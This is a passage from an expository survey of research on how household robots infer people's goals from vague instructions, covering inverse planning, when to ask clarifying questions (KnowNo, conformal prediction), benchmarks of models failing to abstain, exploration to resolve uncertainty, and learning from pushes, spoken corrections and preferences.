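Suppose Alice would have a 10% chance of breaking the vase each time she walked past if she didn't care about it, and no chance if she did. If she didn't care, the vase would survive 20 walks with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$. If both attitudes were equally likely beforehand, finding the vase intact after 20 walks raises the probability that she cares to 89%. A vase that she never walks past would survive either way, so its survival isn't evidence of whether she cares.

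The algorithm failed in this case. When the vase was far from Alice's route but on the robot's, the robot broke it. The robot avoided the vase when the researchers withheld Alice's starting point, because it then also considered pasts in which she had taken that route. In four other small grid worlds, the robot did what the researchers wanted. In one of these, which had a toy train running on a track, a simpler method that penalises every change to the room made the robot break the train immediately to stop it moving.

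In the shelves example, a robot could infer several of the missing requirements from an existing bookcase, which stands upright with its open side facing the room and doesn't block the door. But by the same reasoning, the robot could take the empty alcove as evidence that the person doesn't want shelves there. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred preferences usually favour leaving things as they are, while a task usually requires a change. They add the inferred reward to the task reward, using a weight that they had to tune.

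Earlier experiments gave the algorithm hand-picked features and full knowledge of how each world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced much of this with learned components and reproduced a particular skill in a physics simulator from a single state.

### Words and actions together

CLIPS, short for cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, combines an instruction with the actions that came before it. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, model the person as someone who has a plan for both parties and mentions only a small part of it. The system works in four steps:

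1. It lists the possible goals and computes a joint plan $\pi$ for each.
2. It checks how well each plan predicts the person's actions $a_t$.
3. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to say the instruction $u$ if they had that plan in mind.
4. The robot chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals that remain plausible.

In simplified form, the second and third steps give

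$$P(g, \pi \mid a, u) \;\propto\; P(g)\,P(\pi \mid g)\,P(u \mid \pi)\prod_t P(a_t \mid \pi).$$

The robot doesn't count its own actions as evidence of the person's goal. If it did, it might conclude from having stood still that the goal needs no help, and keep standing still.

The researchers wrote 25 household problems and 30 puzzles to test CLIPS. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and CLIPS brings three of each. In the puzzles, coloured keys open doors of the same colour, and the person wants one of four gems. 100 people each judged 15 of the puzzles.

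| Key puzzles | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Share of right help that was chosen | Length of plan compared with CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 97% | 1.00 |
| People | 67% | 83% | 85% | not measured |
| CLIPS with the instruction only | 55% | 90% | 83% | 1.26 |
| CLIPS with the actions only | 31% | 43% | 40% | 1.68 |
| Literal, most efficient reading | not applicable | 65% | 54% | 1.55 |
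| GPT-4V | 29% | 39% | 37% | not measured |

The person's actions alone were little better than guessing, which would give the true goal a 25% probability among four gems. But actions helped a good deal when combined with the instruction. When the person asked for a red key and there were three, the direction they walked usually showed which one they needed.

CLIPS's judgements also correlated closely with people's, at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for how to help. But the participants only judged what a simulated person wanted. In the tests of plan length, that person was a program that followed a joint plan to its goal, which is how CLIPS assumes people behave. GPT-4V, an early model that accepts images, is also a weak baseline by now.

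### FISER and CEMIR

The fruit and the knife come from HandMeThat, a test with 10,000 text episodes, typically with more than 200 movable objects each. In each episode, a simulated person works towards a hidden goal, stops at a random point and asks for help. The instructions have four levels of difficulty, and at the first they are clear. At the second, the robot has to infer the goal from the person's actions, and at the third also from their choice of words. At the fourth, the available information isn't enough to determine the answer.

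FISER, the method of Wan and colleagues, first works out what the person is asking for, such as a particular book, and only then plans the movements. An optional earlier step infers the person's wider plan. The researchers applied the method to prompts for GPT-4 Turbo and to a small network of about five million parameters that they trained on the benchmark.

Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, compared FISER's prompts with CEMIR. For every action in an episode, CEMIR has one model write a short description of the scene and another draw a picture from it, then gives both to the model that must choose. They ran each of four models three times on 400 episodes, 100 from each level.

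| Share of requests fulfilled | Clear | Needs the actions | Needs the wording too | Not fully resolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 72% | 16% | 5% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, FISER | 80% | 36% | 18% | 17% |
| Small network, straight to actions | 78% | 55% | 36% | 38% |
| Small network, FISER | 89% | 74% | 52% | 43% |
| Small network, FISER and wider plan | 72% | 74% | 52% | 51% |
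| GPT-5, FISER | 81% | 18% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5, CEMIR | 83% | 18% | 7% | 8% |

None of the 16 comparisons between CEMIR and FISER showed a significant difference. For GPT-5 over all levels, CEMIR was ahead by 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 2.3. This is expected, because a picture drawn from the text adds no evidence about the goal. A camera image of a real room could, but the study didn't test that.

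GPT-5 fulfilled more than 80% of the clear requests, so its drop to 18% on the next level mostly reflects difficulty with inferring the goal rather than with planning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 36% on that level in a separate study, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the studies used different samples and different worked examples in the prompts. Newer models may do better than either.

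Explicitly inferring the request clearly helped the small network, but this doesn't explain why the network outperformed people on the two hardest levels. It had trained on thousands of episodes from the same generator, so it had probably learned which goals that generator tends to produce, whereas a household robot gets no such training on its owner's goals.

### How the inference goes wrong

Bayes' rule can only distribute probability among the goals on the robot's list. If the person with the paint tin actually wants the boards as a walkway across a wet floor, and the robot has considered only storage and painting, it will still assign painting a probability of 77%. That figure would be the same if both likelihoods were a hundred times smaller, because the factor cancels. The denominator, however, would fall from 0.078 to 0.00078, so a robot that checked it could at least notice that no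 goal on its list explains the evidence well.

A longer list of possible goals helps but takes more computing time. CLIPS goes through every goal one by one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say stops working when there are too many. Inverse reward design likewise needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward.

The benchmark has a closed list of goals. When the simulated person was making soup, GPT-4 Turbo handed over a radish, on the grounds that some soups contain radish. Wan and colleagues counted this as a wrong intention because the list doesn't include making soup with radish. In a real kitchen, the radish might have been a reasonable guess.

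The likelihoods also assume that people act sensibly. CLIPS and the other methods use some form of the rule

$$P(a \mid g) \propto e^{-\beta\, Q_g(a)},$$

where $Q_g(a)$ is the expected cost of reaching goal $g$ after starting with action $a$. A higher $\beta$ describes a person who makes fewer mistakes. Suppose turning left is 2 units cheaper than turning right for someone who wants the paint, and 2 units dearer for someone who wants the screws. One left turn then multiplies the odds of paint by $e^{2\beta}$, which is about 7 if $\beta$ is 1 and about 400 if $\beta$ is 3. If the person turned left because they had forgotten where the screws were, the second robot would be almost certain of the wrong goal.

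CLIPS reduces this danger by treating $\beta$ as uncertain. But the rule models mistakes as random, while forgetting and habit make people repeat the same mistake. HandMeThat can't be used to measure how much this matters, because its simulated person always follows an optimal plan.

A confident guess can also override what the person said. Suppose the person with the paint tin had asked the robot to "put up" the shelves. If 60% of people who want storage would use those words, and 5% of people who want to paint would use them by mistake, storage becomes the likelier goal again:

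$$\frac{0.018 \times 0.6}{0.018 \times 0.6 + 0.060 \times 0.05} \approx 78\%.$$

If the second figure in the robot's model of language were 30%, the probability of painting would still be about 63%. The robot would then lay the shelves on the floor even though the person had asked it to put them up.

### The case for literal obedience

A literal robot can't override its instructions in favor of a goal it has inferred. It is also easier to predict. If a robot interprets a request partly from a paint tin in the corner, the same words can produce different results on Monday and Tuesday, and the person may not know why. When a literal robot produces a useless result, the person can add the missing instruction. An inferring robot would treat that addition as more evidence, which other evidence may again outweigh.

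When Wan and colleagues made their small network infer the person's wider plan, its success on clear instructions fell from 89% to 72%. They think the extra task left the network less capacity for planning movements. But the network also identified the right object less often on these instructions, in 82% of cases instead of 93%. Shah and colleagues warn that a robot may carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given. In one of their grid worlds, the robot had no task and picked apples because two were already in a basket.

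A robot that follows instructions literally still has to guess. When asked for a red key, it has to pick one of three, and in the key puzzles the literal systems gave the wrong help more than a third of the time. The original five boards on the floor also resulted from following an instruction literally.

A compromise is to obey the instruction where it is explicit and use inference only to choose among the results that satisfy it. With $S$ for the outcomes that meet the specification and $F$ for those that can actually occur, the robot would choose

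$$\omega^{*} = \arg\min_{\omega \,\in\, S \cap F}\; \sum_g P(g \mid e)\, C(\omega, g),$$

where $C(\omega, g)$ is the cost of outcome $\omega$ to someone whose goal is $g$. "Five shelves" permits both arrangements, so the paint tin can decide between them. "Put up five shelves" excludes the floor, whatever else is in the room.

This compromise fails when the instruction is slightly wrong, as when someone who wants shelves asks for 2 cm boards and the house has only 2.2 cm ones. The robot could ask what to do, but if nobody is there to answer, following the instruction literally would leave the person without shelves. Using the thicker boards would serve the person's purpose and almost certainly be the right choice.

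## Asking for clarification

If someone asks for 2 cm boards and the house has only 2.2 cm ones, the robot can ask whether those will do. The person can answer in seconds, and without asking, the robot could only infer the answer. But a robot that asks about every board, screw and bracket leaves the person with much of the work they wanted to avoid, so it needs a rule for when to ask.

### What a question is worth

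The robot should ask when the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the question. If $p$ is the chance that its best guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of asking, it should ask when

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose redoing the shelves takes 20 minutes and asking a question takes half a minute. The robot that found the paint tin was 77% sure that the person wanted to paint, which leaves a 23% chance of error. If it acts without asking, its expected loss is $0.23 \times 20 = 4.6$ minutes, so it should ask. With a 2% chance of error, the expected loss is 0.4 minutes, so it should act. The robot should ask when the chance of error is above $0.5/20 = 2.5\%$.

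A small chance of error can still justify a question if the damage would be large. If a robot has a 2% chance of drilling into a water pipe, and repairs would take 1,000 minutes, guessing loses 20 minutes on average.

Eric Horvitz applied this kind of reasoning to software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). A university lecture by Mutlu quotes Horvitz's principle that ideal action under uncertainty depends on "a consideration of expected utility". Horvitz tested his principles in LookOut, an email assistant that decided when to help schedule a meeting.

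A robot can also look for more evidence or decline the task. The answer to a question may leave some doubt, so a full comparison adds the cost of each option to the loss that remains after it. With invented figures for the paint example, the comparison might look like this:

| Option | Cost now | Chance of still being wrong | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best guess | 0 min | 23% | 4.6 min |
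| Ask the person | 0.5 min | 3% | 1.1 min |
| Look round the garage | 1 min | 10% | 3.0 min |
| Decline | 15 min, the value of the job | none | 15 min |

Here the robot should ask. If the person is out for an hour, the robot would have to wait at least that long for an answer, so it should look around the garage instead. It should decline when every other option would be worse than leaving the task undone, for instance when the only boards in the house would break under a row of books.

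### KnowNo

The rule needs a trustworthy value for $p$, and a language model's own scores are often too confident. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a method that corrects for this by measuring how the scores behave on tasks with known answers. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the request, and writes four candidate actions labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
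2. The model picks the best option, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias related to the length of the sentence.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. If several survive, the robot asks the person to choose. If the right action isn't on the list, the person chooses E and supplies it.

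Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55, the metal bowl scores 0.35 and the threshold is 0.20, both exceed it, so the robot asks which bowl the person means.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into sets of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. The researchers collect $N$ example tasks and label the correct option $y_i$ for each task $x_i$. If $f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the score that the model gave the correct option, then

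$$\kappa_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

is large when the model gave the right answer little weight. The researchers sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is the failure rate they will tolerate. Calling that value $\hat q$, the robot keeps the options

$$C(x) = \{\,y : f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q\,\}.$$

With 400 examples and a tolerated failure rate of 15%, $\hat q$ is the 341st value. If a new task resembles the examples, its $\kappa$ is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions among them. The probability that $\kappa$ is no larger than $\hat q$, and the correct option is kept, is therefore at least $341/401$, or about 85%. This holds however bad the scores are, because a worse model produces a lower threshold and more questions. Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly lower, which keeps more options,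 so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets of examples they might have drawn.

For a task with several steps, the method calibrates on whole sequences and scores each sequence by the lowest score that any correct step in it received. The guarantee then covers the entire task.

Researchers tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The comparison method also asked questions, but it built its list of possible actions by adding options, highest score first, until their scores reached a fixed total.

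| | Asked for help | Correct plan | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, no help | never | 41% | 38% |
| Sorting food, fixed total | 100% of trials | 76% | 72% |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 92% of trials | 76% | 74% |
| Kitchen, no help | never | 62% | 51% |
| Kitchen, fixed total | 81% of trials | 87% | 75% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 67% of trials | 87% | 76% |

KnowNo met its planning targets, but the sorting robot asked for help in nearly every trial and at 58% of its steps. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of action and not the movement. The guarantee also assumes that the text describes every relevant object and that the person answers faithfully.

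The assumption that new tasks resemble the examples is the hardest to meet. A threshold set on kitchen tasks comes with no guarantee for shelf tasks. Even when the assumption holds, the 85% is an average over all tasks, so a robot could get every shelf request wrong and still meet its target if such requests were rare.

### Fewer questions and better ones

Later methods mostly try to reduce the number of questions or to cover more kinds of uncertainty. Guaranteeing a higher success rate leaves more options, and so leads to more questions, until the robot asks too often to be useful. *CoFineLLM* (2025) addresses this by applying conformal prediction while training the language model, so that it learns to give scores that leave fewer options. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) compares the success of KnowNo and other methods at each rate of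 asking. This is fairer than comparing success alone, because a robot can raise its success rate by asking more.

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop this assumption. Their robot samples ten possible sequences of movement from its policy, and a learned model predicts what the camera would show after each. One VLM describes the predicted results in words, and another judges which description fits the request, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction then selects the options that survive:

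- If one sequence survives, the robot carries it out.
- If several options survive, the robot asks what the person meant.
- If only "none of the above" survives, the robot asks the person to take the controls, and learns from the correction.

The judging model tended to overlook meanings that none of the samples served. Suppose someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten samples use the right-hand hole. A model that compares only the samples will probably approve one of them. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model list the possible intentions $\theta$ behind the request $\mathcal{L}$, estimate how likely each is, and judge the options $y$ separately for each:

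$$P(y \mid \mathcal{L}) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid \mathcal{L}).$$

If the model estimates a 0.8 probability that the person is right-handed, it assigns 0.8 to the right-hand hole and 0.2 to "none of the above". With a threshold below 0.2, both options pass, so the robot asks for clarification.

On ambiguous instructions, asking questions raised the success rate by 15 points over a version that trusted the VLM's first choice. Each task had only 20 ambiguous instructions, so the gain is about three more successes per task. When the real robot had to put a cup in a bin, a person intervened for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when people decided for themselves when to step in. But the researchers counted each question as a single step of intervention, so the comparison would look less favourable if answering took much longer.

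These methods still have a problem: they assume that new tasks resemble the ones used for calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this is less plausible when a robot takes several steps, since each action changes the situations that follow. Calibrating on whole sequences of steps helps, but new sequences must still resemble the calibration sequences.

### When the robot has no doubt

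A robot won't ask for clarification if it is confident that boards on the floor are shelves. Suppose its model gives "lay the boards on the floor" a score of 0.98 and "fix them to the wall" 0.01. With a threshold of 0.20, only the first option remains, so the robot doesn't ask. The expected-loss rule doesn't prompt a question either, because a 2% chance of error makes the expected loss only 0.4 minutes.

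Calibration can't remove this problem without making the robot ask too many questions. Suppose the model makes this kind of mistake in 10% of the 400 examples, and it scores the correct option 0.01 in those examples and at least 0.6 in the rest. The 341st value of $\kappa$ is then no more than 0.4, so the threshold is at least 0.6. The robot meets its 85% target and never asks about the shelves. If the model makes the mistake in 20% of the examples, the 341st value is 0.99 and the threshold drops to 0.01. The robot then asks about the shelves, but also about nearly everything else, because most tasks have a second option that scores at least 0.01.

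Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *AmbiK*. They wrote 1,000 kitchen tasks in two versions, one clear and one ambiguous. For instance, the robot is told to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug" when both a ceramic and a glass mug are available. They tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods with four language models, including GPT-4. The robot usually asked for clarification either almost never or almost always, whether or not the task was clear. The GPT models in particular gave their first choice such a high score that the methods usually ruled out every other option.

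In most cases, simply having the model label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" gave more accurate results than the conformal methods. The models are old, and the scenes were only lists of objects. But when the researchers ran KnowNo on its own simpler tasks, their results were consistent with the original ones, so the harder tasks probably explain much of the difference.

Listing possible intentions, as Yuan and colleagues do, can introduce uncertainty where the scores show none, but it works only if the list includes the right intention. A model that represents shelves as five boards of a certain size may list several places on the floor to put them and still omit what the user wants.

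Another approach is to train a model to recognise ambiguity. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) trains models on ambiguous questions about pictures, and rewards a clarifying question over a direct answer. The training also includes clear questions with direct answers, so that the model doesn't learn to ask for clarification every time. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots, with a system that detects ambiguity and holds a conversation of several turns before it moves. Experiments in *CLARA* (2026) support the general approach, since vision-language models overestimated how well they understood vague commands, and clarifying questions brought the results closer to what people intended. Training can help with confident mistakes only if the training data contain similar ones.

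### The Yes-Man benchmark

More recent models also go ahead when they should stop. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested six VLMs as robot planners on 6,069 instructions about 1,250 real images. Unlike the hazardous instructions in RoboHarm, these were harmless, but each had a flaw that should have made the robot *abstain*, either by asking for clarification or by saying why it wouldn't proceed. The robot had a camera and a gripper but no other sensors.

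The table shows how often the models planned to go ahead anyway. The first column of figures combines all six models, and the second gives the rate for the most cautious model in each category.

| Flaw | Example | All six models | Most cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | 59% | 25% |
| Ambiguous referent | "Move the wooden block", with several blocks | 97% | 94% |
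| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there", with no gesture | 88% | 76% |
| Subjective intent | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 75% | 40% |
| Physical infeasibility | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 91% | 74% |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 82% | 55% |
| Contradiction | Hand over a block without touching it | 76% | 64% |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor", when it is already off | 88% | 71% |

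Overall, the models wrongly complied with about 80% of the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate at 61%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (74%), Llama 4 Maverick (81%), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 (83.5%), GPT-5.4 (87%) and Qwen 3.5 27B (91%). GPT-5.4 didn't abstain on any of the 420 instructions with an ambiguous referent. Its most common error across the benchmark was to pick one plausible object and proceed as if the person had named it.

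More reasoning didn't make the models more likely to abstain. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of the instructions without reasoning and on 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may help a model find a workaround when it should stop.

Part of the problem was the prompt, which told the models to be "concise and action-oriented" and to respond with what they would do to complete the task. When the researchers added a description of when to abstain, GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate on 1,000 instructions rose from 15.4% to 88.3%. Adding examples raised it only slightly further. The models could therefore recognise most of these flaws, but only after a designer had described the types of flaw in the prompt.

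The high rates after this change don't show that the models ask at the right times, because every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention. A fair test would add clear instructions that the robot should carry out.

Asking isn't always the best response to these instructions. If two blocks would serve equally well, the robot can just pick one, and even a wrong block may take only seconds to put back. The benchmark also counts as failures some plans to search for a missing object and then fetch it. In a real house, a robot that can't see the rubber duck should probably look in the bathroom before asking anyone.

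### Looking instead of asking

In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026) built CLUE, a system that gathers missing information by exploring. They treat an underspecified task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the robot never sees the full state of the world and has to act on what it has observed so far. With CLUE, the robot also has to infer which states count as success.

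The robot earns +1 if it ends the task in a state that satisfies the request, −1 if it ends it in any other state, and 0 for all other actions. Every action before the end multiplies the final reward by a number $\gamma$ slightly below 1. If the current state satisfies the request with probability $q$, stopping now earns $2q - 1$ on average, while stopping after one more inspection that raises this probability to $q'$ earns $\gamma(2q' - 1)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a robot that is 60% sure expects 0.20 from stopping and 0.76 from an inspection that would make it 90% sure, so it should inspect. A robot that is 98% sure expects 0.96 from stopping and at most 0.95 from inspecting, so it should stop. This applies the cost rule to inspections instead of questions.

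CLUE can't calculate these values exactly because a real building has too many possible states. Instead, a language model keeps a running record of what the robot has confirmed, suspected and ruled out, and what is still uncertain, and uses it to choose the next action.

For example, someone asks a four-legged robot with an arm to find the barrel with the hazardous contents, without specifying what the hazard is or where the barrels are. The robot builds a map as it moves and searches the map for objects that resemble barrels. One candidate turns out not to be a barrel. Tarpaulins cover the others, so the robot pulls them off, reads the signs underneath and finds the dangerous chemicals.

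CLUE completed 13 of 15 tasks across two indoor settings and an outdoor one. A version with step-by-step instructions completed 14, and a planner that committed to its first search result completed 3. The robot attempted each task only once, so the 95% interval for CLUE's success rate is wide, from about 62% to 96%, but the gap between 13 and 3 is hard to attribute to chance. CLUE completed seven of the nine laboratory tasks. A system that described everything in the building beforehand and then searched its descriptions completed two, partly because it couldn't move anything that blocked its view.

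One of CLUE's two failures resembles the example of the boards on the floor. Someone needed "something to carry my robot outside", and CLUE suggested a packing box instead of a cart. More inspection might not have helped, because the system could see the box but had misjudged what the person needed it for.

CLUE assumes that the robot can see the information it needs once it reaches the right place. A robot can read a label on a barrel this way, but it can't see which drink is someone's favourite. CLUE also has no action for asking the user a question during the task, so a household robot would need to combine CLUE's methods with a system like KnowNo.

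### How many questions people tolerate

People seem willing to answer quite a few questions, at least when they expect them. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), 53 people answered questions from a program built to identify a product. They averaged 11.4 questions per product, and half said they would be willing to answer between 6 and 10. But they were paid participants already sitting at a screen, and someone cooking dinner would probably lose patience sooner.

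In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), a robot asked people questions during a shared task. The participants found it helpful and only slightly distracting, but not very comfortable to interact with. A question can therefore burden people in ways that its length in seconds doesn't measure. *ProCompNav* (2026) measures comfort in its own right. One of its studies compares pressing a button with typing an answer. In another, participants wait between 57 seconds and almost three minutes while the robot explores, then answer three yes-or-no questions.

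People also expect a robot to know some things already. Ivanova and colleagues argue that it should always ask about personal preferences, such as which mug to use, but not whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. They consider obvious questions more acceptable when safety is involved. They also cite research in which clarification made up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges where one person follows another's instructions. KnowNo's sorting robot asked at 58% of its steps, which suggests that it asked far more often than a person would, although the measures differ.

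Calibration adds work before the robot starts, because someone has to label examples. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting these examples from the people it lives with. In their own work, labelling 400 examples took an hour and a half for single-step tasks, enough time to answer 180 half-minute questions. For tasks with several steps, it took about four hours.

The rule for asking should account for the disruption a question causes. If a question interrupts someone's work and takes up three minutes of concentration instead of half a minute, the robot should ask about the shelves only when its chance of error exceeds $3/20 = 15\%$, up from 2.5%. It can reduce the disruption by asking while the person is still making the request, but it may not have seen the paint tin by then.

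## Correcting the robot and checking its work

A robot that is 98% sure that boards on the floor are shelves won't ask about them, but the person who finds them there can still object by choosing a better result, pushing the robot's arm or telling it what is wrong. Each reaction is evidence about what the person wanted, and they can give it even if the robot wasn't unsure enough to ask.

### Choosing between two results

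The easiest correction for a person to give is a choice between two results. Systems that learn from such choices, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the rewards of results $A$ and $B$, the probability that the person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

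Let $A$ be an upright shelf unit and $B$ five boards on the floor. If the system starts by giving both a reward of 0, it predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one. Suppose people then choose the unit 9 times out of 10. The best-fitting difference in reward is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If the robot loses 0.01 points for each joule it uses, lifting the boards subtracts about 1.3 points, so the robot now scores more by building the unit.

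The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a person choosing between two results can't record that both are bad. Someone comparing a stack of boards with a strip of boards across the floor will probably choose the stack, and training will then favour stacks.

A choice between two options also provides at most one bit of information, and learning a single reward this way often takes thousands of comparisons, as *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) points out. Even if every answer is reliable, picking out one of 1,000 candidate rewards takes at least ten comparisons, because nine can distinguish only 512.

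### A push on the arm

A push on the robot's arm can provide more information, because it has a direction and a strength. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, imagined a robot carrying a mug from a cabinet to a table. The person thinks the mug is too high and pushes the arm down. A conventional controller gives way and then returns to the planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. Their method treats the push as evidence that the robot's objective was wrong:

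1. The robot plans the path $\xi_R$ with the highest score $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_R)$. Here $\Phi$ adds up features such as the mug's height, and $\theta$ holds their weights.
2. When the person pushes, the program bends the path smoothly in the direction of the push. It treats the result, $\xi_H$, as the path the person wants.
3. The program changes the weights according to the difference between the paths:

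$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\bigr).$$

4. The robot plans the rest of its movement with the new weights.

Suppose height starts with a weight of 0, and a person's push lowers the path's average height from 50 to 30 cm. If $\alpha$, which scales each change in weight, is 0.05, the new weight is $0.05 \times (30 - 50) = -1$. Greater height now lowers the score, so the robot keeps the mug low after the person lets go.

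Bajcsy and colleagues tested this on a robot arm with three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it closer to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. In all three, people spent significantly less effort and time pushing the arm than they did with a robot that returned to its original path. But the researchers had chosen the desired behaviour and shown it to participants, so the study measured how well people could convey an objective they had been given. Such an objective may be clearer than one of their own.

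The method also needs a list of relevant features in advance. If $\Phi$ includes a board's speed and its distance from the person but not its height, no amount of pushing can teach the robot that shelves belong off the floor.

People rarely change only one thing when they push a robot's arm. Someone lowering the mug may also tilt it, and the update would then treat the tilt as intended. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) reduce this problem by changing only the weight of the feature the person most probably meant to correct. A person who wants to change two things may then have to push twice. The researchers also explain that learning a reward, and not just a new path, helps because a robot pushed closer to one table will then move closer to a second table as well.

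### Correcting the robot by speaking

A person who is too far away to push the robot's arm can still correct it by speaking. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that accepts spoken corrections during a task. A VLM turns the request and the camera images into a short command, such as "grasp the cup", and the VLA π0 turns the command into movement. The VLM normally chooses a command every second, but a spoken correction makes it choose a new one immediately.

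In one task, the robot was clearing a table and had picked up a bowl to throw it away. When the person said "that's not trash", the robot put the bowl back down. The VLM receives the words together with the current images, so it can work out what "that" refers to.

Training such a system requires examples of people interrupting robots. The researchers gave another VLM recorded scenes and the skill the robot used next in each, and had it invent something a person might have said beforehand. When trained without these invented remarks, the system ignored corrections such as "this is not trash".

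Shi and colleagues compared several systems at clearing tables, making sandwiches and picking groceries from a shelf. A rater who didn't know which system was running scored 20 trials per task for each system. Hi Robot's commands matched the person's intent and the scene over 40% more often, on average, than those of GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model that hadn't been trained on the robot's data. One of GPT-4o's commands was "pick up bermuda triangle". A single π0 policy without the separate VLM didn't react to corrections. When a human expert chose the commands, π0 carried them out almost perfectly, so most of Hi Robot's remaining errors probably came from choosing the wrong command.

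The correction changes the robot's next command but doesn't retrain either model. Unless something stores the correction, the robot could try to throw away the same bowl the next evening.

### What a single correction means

If the robot stores a correction, it has to decide how widely to apply it. Suppose it has left five boards flat on the floor, and a person stands one up against the wall. The person may want only that board upright, or all the boards, or every piece of furniture in the room.

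All three rules are consistent with what the person did. To compare them using Bayes' rule, suppose the room contains 12 pieces of furniture, counting the boards, and the person is equally likely to start with any piece their rule covers. The starting probabilities below are invented.

| What the person wants upright | Before the correction | Chance of starting with this board | After one correction | After a second board |
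|---|---|---|---|---|
| This board | 20% | 1 | 57% | 0% |
| All five boards | 70% | 1/5 | 40% | 98% |
| All 12 pieces | 10% | 1/12 | 2% | 2% |

A second correction would almost settle how broadly the robot should apply the first, but a person who expects the robot to understand after one correction won't make another. The robot may then apply the first correction too narrowly, leaving the person to deal with four more boards, or too broadly, and stand the coffee table on its end.

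Even the most sensible rule on the list, "all boards upright", doesn't produce shelves. A robot that learned it would lean five boards against the wall, where they would hold no books.

Even an incomplete explanation can help here. In *Masked IRL*, a robot arm carries a mug past a person and a laptop. Someone who guides the arm along a detour may want it to avoid the laptop, stay near the person or move in curves. If they also say "stay away" without saying from what, the words and the detour together suggest the laptop.

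Hwang and colleagues give a language model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. The model looks for the object that explains the difference and completes the instruction. A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene matter for it. Training adds a penalty

$$\sum_j (1 - m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\bigr|,$$

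where $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ matters and 0 if it doesn't, $r$ is the learned reward for instruction $\ell$, and $s^{(j)}$ is the scene $s$ with random noise added to number $j$. The penalty discourages the reward from depending on anything the model marked as irrelevant, such as the person's position when the instruction is about the laptop.

The model's answers included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time. Guessing would have been right between a third and half of the time, because there were only three objects and each instruction left out either the object or whether to approach or avoid it. In a separate test with clear instructions, a method without the penalty needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well. The first result may not carry over to a home, where rooms contain far more than three objects, but the principle applies to the shelves. If the person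 says "so they can hold books" while lifting a board, leaning it against the wall no longer fits the instruction.

Mehta and Losey combine evidence differently in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Their method learns one reward model from all three kinds of feedback.

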